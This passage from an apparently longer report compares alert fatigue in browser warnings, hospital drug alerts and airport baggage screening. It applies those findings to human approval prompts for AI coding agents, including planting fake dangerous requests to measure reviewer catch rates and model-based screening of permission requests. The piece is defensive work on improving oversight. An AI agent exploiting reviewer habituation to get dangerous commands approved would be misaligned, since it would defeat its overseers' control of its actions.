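In 2014, repetition seemed to have almost no effect on how well swiping worked. In the replication, swiping still more than doubled the share of people who noticed the instruction after 20 dialogs, but that share had fallen by 18 points. The swipe also became routine. The median time spent on the last dialog before the instruction fell from 32 seconds for people who saw one dialog to under 5 seconds for those who saw 20. Some of that drop comes from learning how to swipe, but a practised gesture probably also takes less thought.

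Busse and colleagues then tested whether people are more attentive when they have money to lose. They analysed 1,236 participants, some of whom earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each safe message they opened, up to 50 cents. Opening a message from an unknown signer lost them the whole bonus. Everyone could collect the full amount afterwards, but they didn't know this during the task. Compared with no bonus, the smaller payment reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14.

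Swiping did better in this experiment. Going from 1 to 20 practice dialogs raised the share of wrong choices by 16 points with an ordinary dialog, but by only about 1 point with swiping. The paper's two tests therefore gave different results on how well swiping works after repeated use, though both found that it helped after 20 dialogs.

The bonus result suggests that Anthropic's testers might have caught more dangerous commands if they had had something at stake. It doesn't show how many more, because losing 50 cents is very different from losing a project, and checking the dialogs was the participants' main task.

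### Number matching in sign-in prompts

Many companies ask employees to confirm a login by tapping "approve" on their phone. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee gives in and approves one. Uber said this happened to one of its contractors in September 2022.

With number matching, the login screen displays a short number that the user must type into the app on their phone. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user can't approve the request by reflex.

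A correct number shows only that the person answering could see the login screen or was in contact with someone who could, not that they judged the request. An attacker can phone an employee, pretend to be from technical support and read out the number, or display it on a fake login page. If fraudulent logins fall after a company introduces number matching, the drop reflects how many attackers this stops, not how carefully employees think about each request.

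An agent's prompt usually appears on the screen of the person who started the agent, so copying a number from that screen would prove very little. Number matching would be more useful if the prompt went to a phone, because it could stop someone from approving a request from a session they weren't looking at. Typing the name of the folder the agent wants to delete would at least draw the user's attention to the action, as retyping the publisher's name did. Checking whether the user has judged the action requires more, such as asking them for a reason.

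### How agent prompts differ

Agent prompts vary more than browser warnings, but users seem likely to habituate to the approval box even if its contents keep changing. In the app store experiment, the permissions varied inside a box that always looked the same, and people still became much less likely to refuse the forbidden ones. The store had only 17 permissions, far fewer than the commands an agent can propose, so attention to agent prompts might fall more slowly. However, participants saw fewer than five warnings a day, while many agent users see dozens.

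It's less clear that changing the box's appearance would help for long, because a busy agent user could see all 16 of the app store's designs in a morning. Participants in that study also only had to look for four forbidden permissions they had already learned. A jiggling box might get a developer to look at `python3 setup.py`, but it wouldn't show them what the script does.

Swiping or retyping is more promising when reserved for a small number of dangerous actions. Requiring it for every action would slow users down and give them more practice at doing it automatically. At 5 seconds each, 100 swipes would take over 8 minutes, and retyping would take longer.

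Participants in these experiments also lost little by refusing, since they could choose another app, skip a game or leave a message unopened. Refusing an agent's command may hold up work that the user needs, which gives them more reason to approve it. But they also have more to lose from a bad approval, so the experiments don't show whether users would approve an agent's commands more or less readily than participants ignored warnings.

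Finally, agent prompts often arrive while the user is doing something else. In remarks reported by the security company Pindrop, Vance said people were significantly less likely to ignore a security message when it didn't compete with another task. He worked with Chrome's engineers to find better moments for warnings, such as when a video had finished or a page was loading. An agent that has other work to do could similarly hold a request until the user reaches a break, but an agent that can't continue without the answer would have to wait.

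## Medication alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the ordering system compares it with the patient's current drugs and recorded allergies. It may also check the dose, the patient's age or how well their kidneys work. The rules for these checks come from a knowledge base of combinations and doses that could cause harm. Hospitals usually buy one from a supplier, though some write their own. If the order breaks a rule, the doctor sees an alert.

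Many of these alerts are false alarms, because the system knows much less about the patient than the doctor does. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, explain that a basic system only checks whether the patient's allergy list includes the drug or a related one. More complex systems also check whether the patient has taken the drug safely before. The allergy list may also be wrong. Légat and colleagues describe a group of patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance even though a skin test had been negative. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had a penicillin allergy recorded again without good reason.

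Medication alerts differ from agent prompts in who proposes the action. A doctor has usually chosen the drug before the alert appears, so accepting the alert means changing their mind. A user who refuses an agent's command is only rejecting the agent's proposal. Doctors may therefore override alerts more readily than users approve commands, and override rates from hospitals don't apply directly to agents.

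### Notices, dismissible alerts and hard stops

*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) describes three kinds of warning that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used in an outpatient system it had built.

| Type of warning | What the doctor has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing. Text appears at the top of the ordering screen. | Omeprazole, for stomach acid, can raise the antifungal drug voriconazole to toxic levels |
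| Dismissible alert | Cancel a drug or give a reason for continuing | Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, can cause poisoning from digoxin, a heart drug |
| Hard stop | Cancel one of the drugs, because the system won't accept both | Febuxostat, for gout, can make azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, damage the bone marrow |

The dismissible alert is most like an agent's permission prompt, and the hard stop works like a deny rule. Some hospitals use a near-hard stop, which blocks the order but lets the doctor get an exception, usually by phoning the pharmacy.

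Passive notices are easy to miss, but they can work well when they tell doctors something they want to know. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a Boston emergency department that put a red highlight around the checkbox of anything already ordered during the patient's visit. After adjusting for how busy the department was and other factors, the researchers estimated that accidental duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans. Duplicate drug orders didn't change significantly, but there had been only 225 in the previous year.

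Horng and colleagues compared the year before each change with the year after, without a control group. They also counted a duplicate only if someone later cancelled one of the two orders, so the figures leave out duplicates that nobody noticed. Still, a doctor about to repeat a blood test by accident has no reason to ignore the highlight, while one who has deliberately chosen a risky drug may need more persuading.

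### Are doctors wrong to override alerts?

The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss in order to proceed. A widely cited 2006 review reported rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

Poly and colleagues also looked at whether doctors were right to override the alerts. In most of the studies that assessed this, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against guidelines, the patient's chart and the prescriber's stated reason. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies and varied with the subject of the alert.

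| Subject of the alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 63.4–100% |
| Interactions between drugs | 0–95% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Risks for older patients | 14.3–57% |

Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but each study set its own criteria. The range of 0% to 95% for interactions probably reflects differences in those criteria, in the alerts, and in how careful the doctors were.

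A doctor may also override an alert after taking it into account. "Will monitor" was one of the two most common reasons doctors gave for overriding, and it's often the right response to a drug interaction. If a doctor reads the alert, keeps both drugs and orders an extra blood test, the system records an override even though the doctor used the warning well.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that a large teaching hospital's system generated 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021, and that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of all the alerts were about combining two kinds of blood thinner. The system also checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could warn about drugs that the patient wasn't taking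 at the same time.

In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the other ten, the doctor was already dealing with the risk or the alert wasn't relevant. If doctors faced the same mix when prescribing, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override about 91% of them. That is well within the range of override rates that hospitals report, so a high rate may reflect bad alerts rather than careless doctors.

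Some overrides are dangerous, however. The review by Poly and colleagues included five studies of harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. Even a small error rate can affect many patients. If the 3.2% figure applied to every override at the teaching hospital, about 1,100 overrides would have needed a pharmacist's advice.

### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers have used "alert fatigue" to describe two processes. One is cognitive overload, in which people receive too many alerts, many of them useless, and don't have the time or energy to pick out the ones that matter. The other is desensitisation, or habituation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. The browser experiments measured this effect in the laboratory. Hospitals should remove useless alerts if overload is the main problem, and change how alerts look or retire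 old ones if desensitisation is.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records covered 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

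The researchers tested for overload by comparing clinicians on how many alerts they received, how many patients they saw and how many illnesses those patients had. There were over a million alerts, too many to read and judge which were useful, so the researchers counted repeats, meaning alerts shown again to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

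Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. Neither the number of patients they saw nor the number of visits made a difference. The results suggest that the alerts themselves wear clinicians down more than a busy schedule does.

The 30% fall is relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% if each visit brought one more. The typical clinician received about 3.2 reminders per visit, so the number accepted per visit would go from roughly 0.64 to 0.59. The extra reminder would not lead the clinician to act on more of them, possibly because clinicians have time to act on only so many in a visit, however carefully they read them.

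Many clinicians may have overridden repeated reminders because they were sticking to a decision they had already made, rather than because they failed to notice them. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. Sticking to an earlier decision would still be a good reason to stop repeating the reminder.

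The study compared different clinicians, so other differences between them could explain some of the results. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would predict. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor was responsible, such as having patients who take many drugs. If so, unmeasured differences could also have contributed to the 30% figure.

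The drug alerts provided little evidence either way because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for the rate to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for doctors.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and 46 clinicians. If the clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have been highest at first and then fallen. Acceptance followed this pattern for only one reminder, for flu vaccines in patients over 65, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers therefore found no evidence of desensitisation.

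Six reminders are not many, though, and these clinicians were already used to reminders, typically receiving more than 4,000 a year. They may have stopped paying attention to the format long before the new ones arrived, much as people in the app store experiment got used to a permission box even though its contents kept changing. Ancker and colleagues accept that so much exposure could have hidden an effect.

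Studies differ on whether hospital staff respond to alerts less over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital whose system displays warnings beside the order instead of in pop-ups. The average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. But *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) tracked a reminder to ask cancer patients about smoking and found that the share of reminders staff completed stayed stable for a year.

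Evidence from hospitals supports overload from useless and repeated alerts more strongly than desensitisation as a cause of alert fatigue. Both could contribute, and Ancker proposes showing a clinician the same alert about the same patient less often, which would help in either case.

### Sorting alerts by severity

Hospitals can also make the most serious warnings look and behave differently from the rest. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts from two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital sorted its alerts into tiers by severity and used hard stops for the top tier. The other displayed all its alerts the same way.

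Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers, where the system required them to, and 34% at the hospital without tiers. Moderately severe alerts are a more informative comparison because doctors at both hospitals could dismiss them. Doctors accepted 29% of these with tiers and 10% without.

The doctors at the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as their training, their patients or their trust in the system. If doctors at the first hospital were already more willing to follow alerts, they would have accepted more of them even without tiers. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to one design or the other would tend to even out these differences.

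It's also unclear why tiers help. They tell doctors which alerts matter, but they can also reduce interruptions. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide summarising the results, attributes the higher acceptance of moderate alerts to fewer interruptions.

Brigham and Women's lost most of its tiering in May 2015, when it replaced its own outpatient system with one from Epic, a commercial supplier. Every interaction alert in the new system interrupted the doctor, and only a colour, an icon and a label showed how serious it was. Interrupting alerts about interactions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Doctors' acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and their acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

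Wright and colleagues found that acceptance fell even for drug pairs in both knowledge bases, so the decline did not come only from alerts about the many pairs the new one added, which doctors might have been right to dismiss. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. Ciprofloxacin with tizanidine, a muscle relaxant, was in a tier of pairs that an expert panel had said nobody should ever combine. The old system's hard stops had blocked all 56 attempts to combine them. In the new system, doctors accepted 8 of 37 alerts about the pair, so the hard stops had been preventing orders that many doctors would otherwise have placed.

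The hospital changed other things at the same time. The new system let doctors dismiss several alerts with one click. The old system had shown an alert as soon as the doctor picked a drug, but the new one waited until the doctor signed all the orders. By then the doctor had done more work and had more reason to carry on. People may be similarly reluctant to stop an agent that asks for approval at the end of a long task.

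Wright and colleagues think the loss of tiers probably mattered most, and they cite Paterno's figures in support. They describe those figures as a change within one system after it introduced tiers, but Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals over the same year. This makes the figures weaker support than Wright and colleagues suggest.

Tiers also depend on agreement about what is severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. Brigham and Women's put the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, in its middle tier, where doctors could dismiss the alerts. Researchers in Philadelphia chose the same pair for a near-hard stop.

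### Hard stops and delayed treatment

Patients who take warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that began in August 2006 at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. It included 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors. Half saw an alert that blocked the order and said the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The other half got the standard warning, a phone call from a pharmacist.

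Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacist or by entering in the alert that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They made that entry only seven times.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the near-hard-stop group. In the other group, the system silently recorded 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, and clinicians didn't reorder the drug after 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar write that the near-hard stop made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds of reordering. The share of orders that clinicians reordered was about half as large, at 43% compared with 86.5%.

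The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, an average of nearly four each, so some clinicians evidently tried again after the system blocked them. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may get used to even a near-hard stop, or they may learn how to get past it.

The alert delayed treatment that some patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

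The university's ethics board ended the trial early because of these four cases. Before agreeing to the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical. It agreed on condition that the researchers check for problems every month. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that the board stopped the trial after six of the planned seven months.

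Four patients is about one in 13 of those whose orders triggered the alert, which is a lot for a safety measure. But nobody counted the bleeds that the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harm. The trial shows that a hard stop needs a fast way to get an exception. An agent that can't restart a failed server until someone approves the restart could prolong an outage.

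A hard stop is easier to justify when waiting does little harm. According to Horng and colleagues, Procop and colleagues studied a system that blocked duplicate orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests. Doctors who still wanted a repeat had to phone the laboratory, which they did for only about 3% of blocked orders. Over two years, the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs for materials and laboratory staff. This figure does not account for the time doctors spent on the phone.

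The 3% override rate suggests that most of the duplicates were unnecessary, since a doctor who needed a result could get one with a call. But some doctors may have gone without a useful test because calling was too much trouble, and the override rate doesn't measure how often that happened.

### Does removing alerts help?

If useless alerts cause people to miss important ones, removing them should improve the response to the rest. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of orders with alerts that doctors and other staff cancelled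 rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

This small improvement may not reflect better attention. The researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

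The change removed the intermediate interaction alerts and left only the severe ones. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, this would have raised the average acceptance rate from 2.1% to 3.9% without anyone paying more attention.

The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital didn't change their rules. Staff accepted the same share of duplicate alerts as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts. Staff still saw an alert on about one order in six, so the hospital may not have removed enough alerts to make a difference.

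In March 2016, Brigham and Women's Hospital hid the least severe drug interaction alerts in its new system unless doctors asked to see them. The number of interaction alerts that interrupted doctors fell by half. Doctors accepted 12.7% of the most severe alerts, up from 9.1%, and 9.2% of medium-severity alerts, up from 6.9%. Wright and colleagues compared acceptance within each severity tier before and after the change, so a different mix of severities can't explain the rise.

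Removing alerts seems to help a little, though doctors still overrode seven of every eight of the most severe alerts. The hospital kept its alerts about allergies, doses and other risks, so total medication alerts fell by only about a fifth, from 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Wright and colleagues also suggest that once doctors have stopped trusting a system, removing its worst alerts may not be enough to restore their trust.

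A programme reported since 2024 made a larger cut in absolute terms. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that removed two types of non-critical alert, which had appeared about 13,000 times a month. The paper found no significant change in what doctors prescribed afterwards. This is reassuring about safety, because it suggests that the alerts hadn't been affecting decisions, but it doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts. The doctors had plenty of room to improve, as 55% of those surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

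Two other studies from the same period each tested a single alert, with very different results. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* describes a randomised trial across 38 clinics in which an alert about diagnosing and treating headaches did not improve patients' headaches. Doctors overrode or dismissed it 83% of the time. When researchers checked 1,355 patients' records, 46% either had no confirmed diagnosis of the kind of headache the alert was meant for or were already seeing a neurologist.

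By contrast, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert for patients with sinus infections that did change prescribing. The researchers first recorded when the alert would have appeared without showing it, then let it interrupt doctors. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, while other care for the infection changed little. Doctors typically took seven seconds to respond. This wasn't a randomised trial, but such a large improvement suggests that doctors will still act on an interruption that helps with the decision they are making.

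Hospitals may not know which of their alerts are like this. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff who manage the alerts said their organisation judges an alert by whether it appears when it is supposed to and gives accurate information, not by whether doctors accept it or patients do better. The staff were reluctant to add new alerts because there were already too many, but they seldom changed or retired old ones.

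## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides whether to let it through or have it searched. As with an agent's approval prompts, nearly every item is harmless and the decisions are quick. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) cites average inspection times of 3 to 5 seconds per bag. Unlike most users of approval gates, airports also measure how often the reviewer catches a threat.

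### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They could look at each image for as long as they wanted, and the tools were no harder to see when they were rare. The increase in misses when targets are rare is known as the prevalence effect.

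Experts also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 healthy ones into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic.

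The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But in the laboratory they knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that new airport screeners also miss rare targets.

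The rarity of each kind of threat seems to matter, as well as the rarity of threats overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who answers an agent's prompts could likewise be good at spotting a dangerous delete command and still miss the agent's first request to upload a password.

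### Stricter standards and shorter searches

The prevalence effect has two main explanations. One is that an object has to look more suspicious before people report it as a threat, which researchers call a shift in the decision criterion. The other is that people stop searching sooner because looking longer almost never turns anything up.

In one experiment from *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually raised and lowered the share of images with targets over 1,000 trials. According to the abstract, which Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people's criterion (how readily they reported a target) and the time they took to answer "no target" followed these changes, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from other objects) did not.

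If *H* is the percentage of targets that people report and *F* is the percentage of harmless cases they wrongly report, sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The radiologists wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Together with their hit rates, these figures give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists needed stronger evidence to report a case in the clinic. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.37 versus 1.79), but with so few planted cases this difference could be due to chance.

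*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but sensitivity didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. These results don't rule out early quitting, because someone who looks at fewer objects will report fewer real threats and fewer false ones.

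If the criterion is the problem, the remedy is to make people expect more threats or to penalize misses more heavily. If people quit too early, it makes more sense to slow them down or point out what they haven't looked at. Penalties for answering too fast made people take longer, but they still missed many rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that used an eye tracker to show people the parts of the image they had not yet examined. People didn't search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets. A countdown on an agent's "allow" button may therefore annoy users and do little to reduce missed threats.

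Fleck and Mitroff found a third source of misses. Some people notice the target just after pressing the wrong key. Half of their 20 participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of images had a target, these participants missed 10% of the targets, compared with 31% for those who couldn't correct themselves. In later experiments, people who could correct their answers still missed more targets when targets were rare. Even so, a harness could easily offer correction by holding an approved command for a few seconds before running it, with a button to take the approval back.

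### How threat image projection works

Many countries require airports to test screeners during their normal work with a system called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to images of real bags. A test has four steps:

1. As a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software adds a fake threat to its image.
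2. The screener has a limited time to respond. Reporting a threat counts as a hit, and anything else counts as a miss.
3. A message reveals the fake, whether or not the screener caught it. If a screener at a checkpoint reports a threat when there is no fake, a message tells them that too, so they know that whatever they saw is really in the bag.
4. The system records the result. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score is too low have to take remedial training.

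The fake image has to fit what the screener can see. Checkpoint screeners can see the passengers and their luggage, so an image of an extra bag would reveal the test. Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of passengers, so the software can show them an entire fake bag.

Fox News (2015) reports that 501 of the 830 officers at Orlando's airport failed in one month, meaning they scored below the pass mark. They did not necessarily miss most of the fake threats. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, called the result an anomaly and said scores had improved the following month.

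The TSA also sends undercover agents through checkpoints with fake bomb parts, which tests the whole checkpoint, not just the person at the screen. Police Magazine (2007) reports that screeners failed 75% of 70 such tests in Los Angeles and 60% of 75 at Chicago O'Hare. A gap this size could just about be due to chance, so it's hard to say whether O'Hare was really better.

### Do planted threats improve detection?

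Threat image projection can measure screeners' performance without improving it. To show an improvement, researchers need to compare how many unplanted threats people find with and without planted ones. Becker and colleagues made this comparison with students searching for letters on a screen.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary screens contained one. About half of the students also saw 50 planted Ts scattered among 250 ordinary screens, and were shown each planted T circled in a message after they answered. The rest saw a single burst of 50 extra screens, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra screens, and neither reported significantly more false ones. The fourth experiment scattered the planted targets and used two kinds of target. The share of ordinary targets that students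 found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

The improvement was modest and depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but saw only one of them as a plant, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes similar to the targets planted most often, which may explain why. Plants without feedback still improved detection of the more frequently planted letter, but feedback seemed to help with the less frequently planted one.

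In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes the 2013 study of new airport screeners, who searched several sets of images. Banned items were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the last one. This result doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted until their next shift.

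*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies tested in a 2007 study, only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets. The bursts also caused more false alarms. False alarms matter less for an agent's user than for an airport with a long queue, because the user may only have to reread a harmless command and allow it on the second attempt.

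Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than those without it. The airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the US system are classified, so outsiders can't check how much planted threats help there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image. Planting could still help when only one person reviews, as with most agent approval prompts.

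### Planted requests at an approval gate

A similar test for agents would put a fake dangerous request among a reviewer's normal prompts. The request might be to delete a folder outside the project or send a password file to an unknown address. In Anthropic's experiment, each of the 1,053 testers received one planted command, but a company could plant requests regularly and follow the same team over time.

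Approving a fake request must not run anything. In the safest design, the harness creates only the text of the prompt, with no tool call behind it. The agent shouldn't see the fake or the reviewer's answer, because a refusal of something it never requested could confuse it. If the reviewer clicks "always allow" on a fake, the harness must not save the rule.

As soon as the reviewer answers a planted request, a message should identify it as a test and explain what made it dangerous. If they refuse a request and no message appears, they know that the agent made the request and that someone should find out why. Ordinary prompts are better left without feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in studies that gave feedback after every answer, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Showing "Correct, this was safe" after each approval could have the same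 effect.

The fakes should cover many kinds of danger, since the students got no better at finding letters that the researchers hadn't planted. Each fake should contain enough information for a careful reader to recognise the danger. The harness should also record refusals of ordinary requests, because otherwise a team could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything.

Measuring reviewers takes far fewer plants than training them. Evans and colleagues kept their planted cancers rare so that the radiologists' working conditions would barely change. In Becker's experiments with scattered plants, at least one in six of the screens that students saw were planted. In the earlier example of a filter that flags 517 requests, 18 of them dangerous, reaching one in six would take about 100 plants. These would raise the share of dangerous-looking requests from 3.5% to about 19%, but would give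 reviewers about a fifth more prompts to read.

The training effect might not carry over to agent prompts at all, because the students learned where to look for a shape, while an agent's user has to understand a command. Planted threats might still help by making users expect danger, but only a test with agent prompts could show this.

### How many plants a team needs

A company that wants to know whether a new prompt design has raised a team's catch rate from 50% to 70% would learn very little from ten plants. A team that catches half of all plants on average would catch seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time.

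A standard formula gives the number of plants needed before the change and again after it:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one. With rates of 50% and 70%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90.3, so the company needs 91 plants for each design, 182 in total. Comparing two teams takes the same number. Checking one team against a fixed standard of 50% takes about 47 plants if its true rate is 70%.

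If each reviewer answers 50 prompts a day, including one plant, a team of five would reach 91 plants in 19 working days. One reviewer would need 91 working days, or more than four months, and their attention could change in that time, so it makes sense to report catch rates for teams and not rank individuals on a handful of tests. Even a team's result mostly describes those five people, so a company that wants to know the catch rate across all its reviewers should test more of them.

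### Can reviewers spot the fakes?

Planted tests stop working if reviewers can recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A fake agent request could also stand out, for example by naming a folder that doesn't exist or being unrelated to the current task. None of the radiologists reported noticing a planted mammogram, but each saw only about eight test cases in nine months, and these were real images with invented names. Agent users would see planted requests more often. Companies could base the fakes on requests from real incidents, fill in details from the current project and retire each one after a few uses.

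Reviewers may also resent being tricked, especially if a low score could get them fired. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search (2012)* reported that participants found more targets when they were misled about how many they had missed, but reviewers who discovered that their employer had done this might reasonably stop believing its warnings. A company can tell reviewers that some requests are fake without saying when they will appear. It can also reveal each fake right after the reviewer responds, and use the results to improve the prompts before blaming reviewers.

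The time lost to planted tests is harder to justify for a developer working alone, who already gets too many prompts and can switch them off. The tests make more sense for people whose job is to review requests from many agents, because they see enough prompts to produce a useful catch rate and their employer can set aside time for the tests.

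## Screening by a model before a person is asked

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a second model answer most of a coding agent's requests for permission. The agent proposes an action, the second model allows or blocks it, and the user hears about it only if the agent can't find an acceptable way forward. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Codex's version, which works alongside a sandbox, is called Auto-review.

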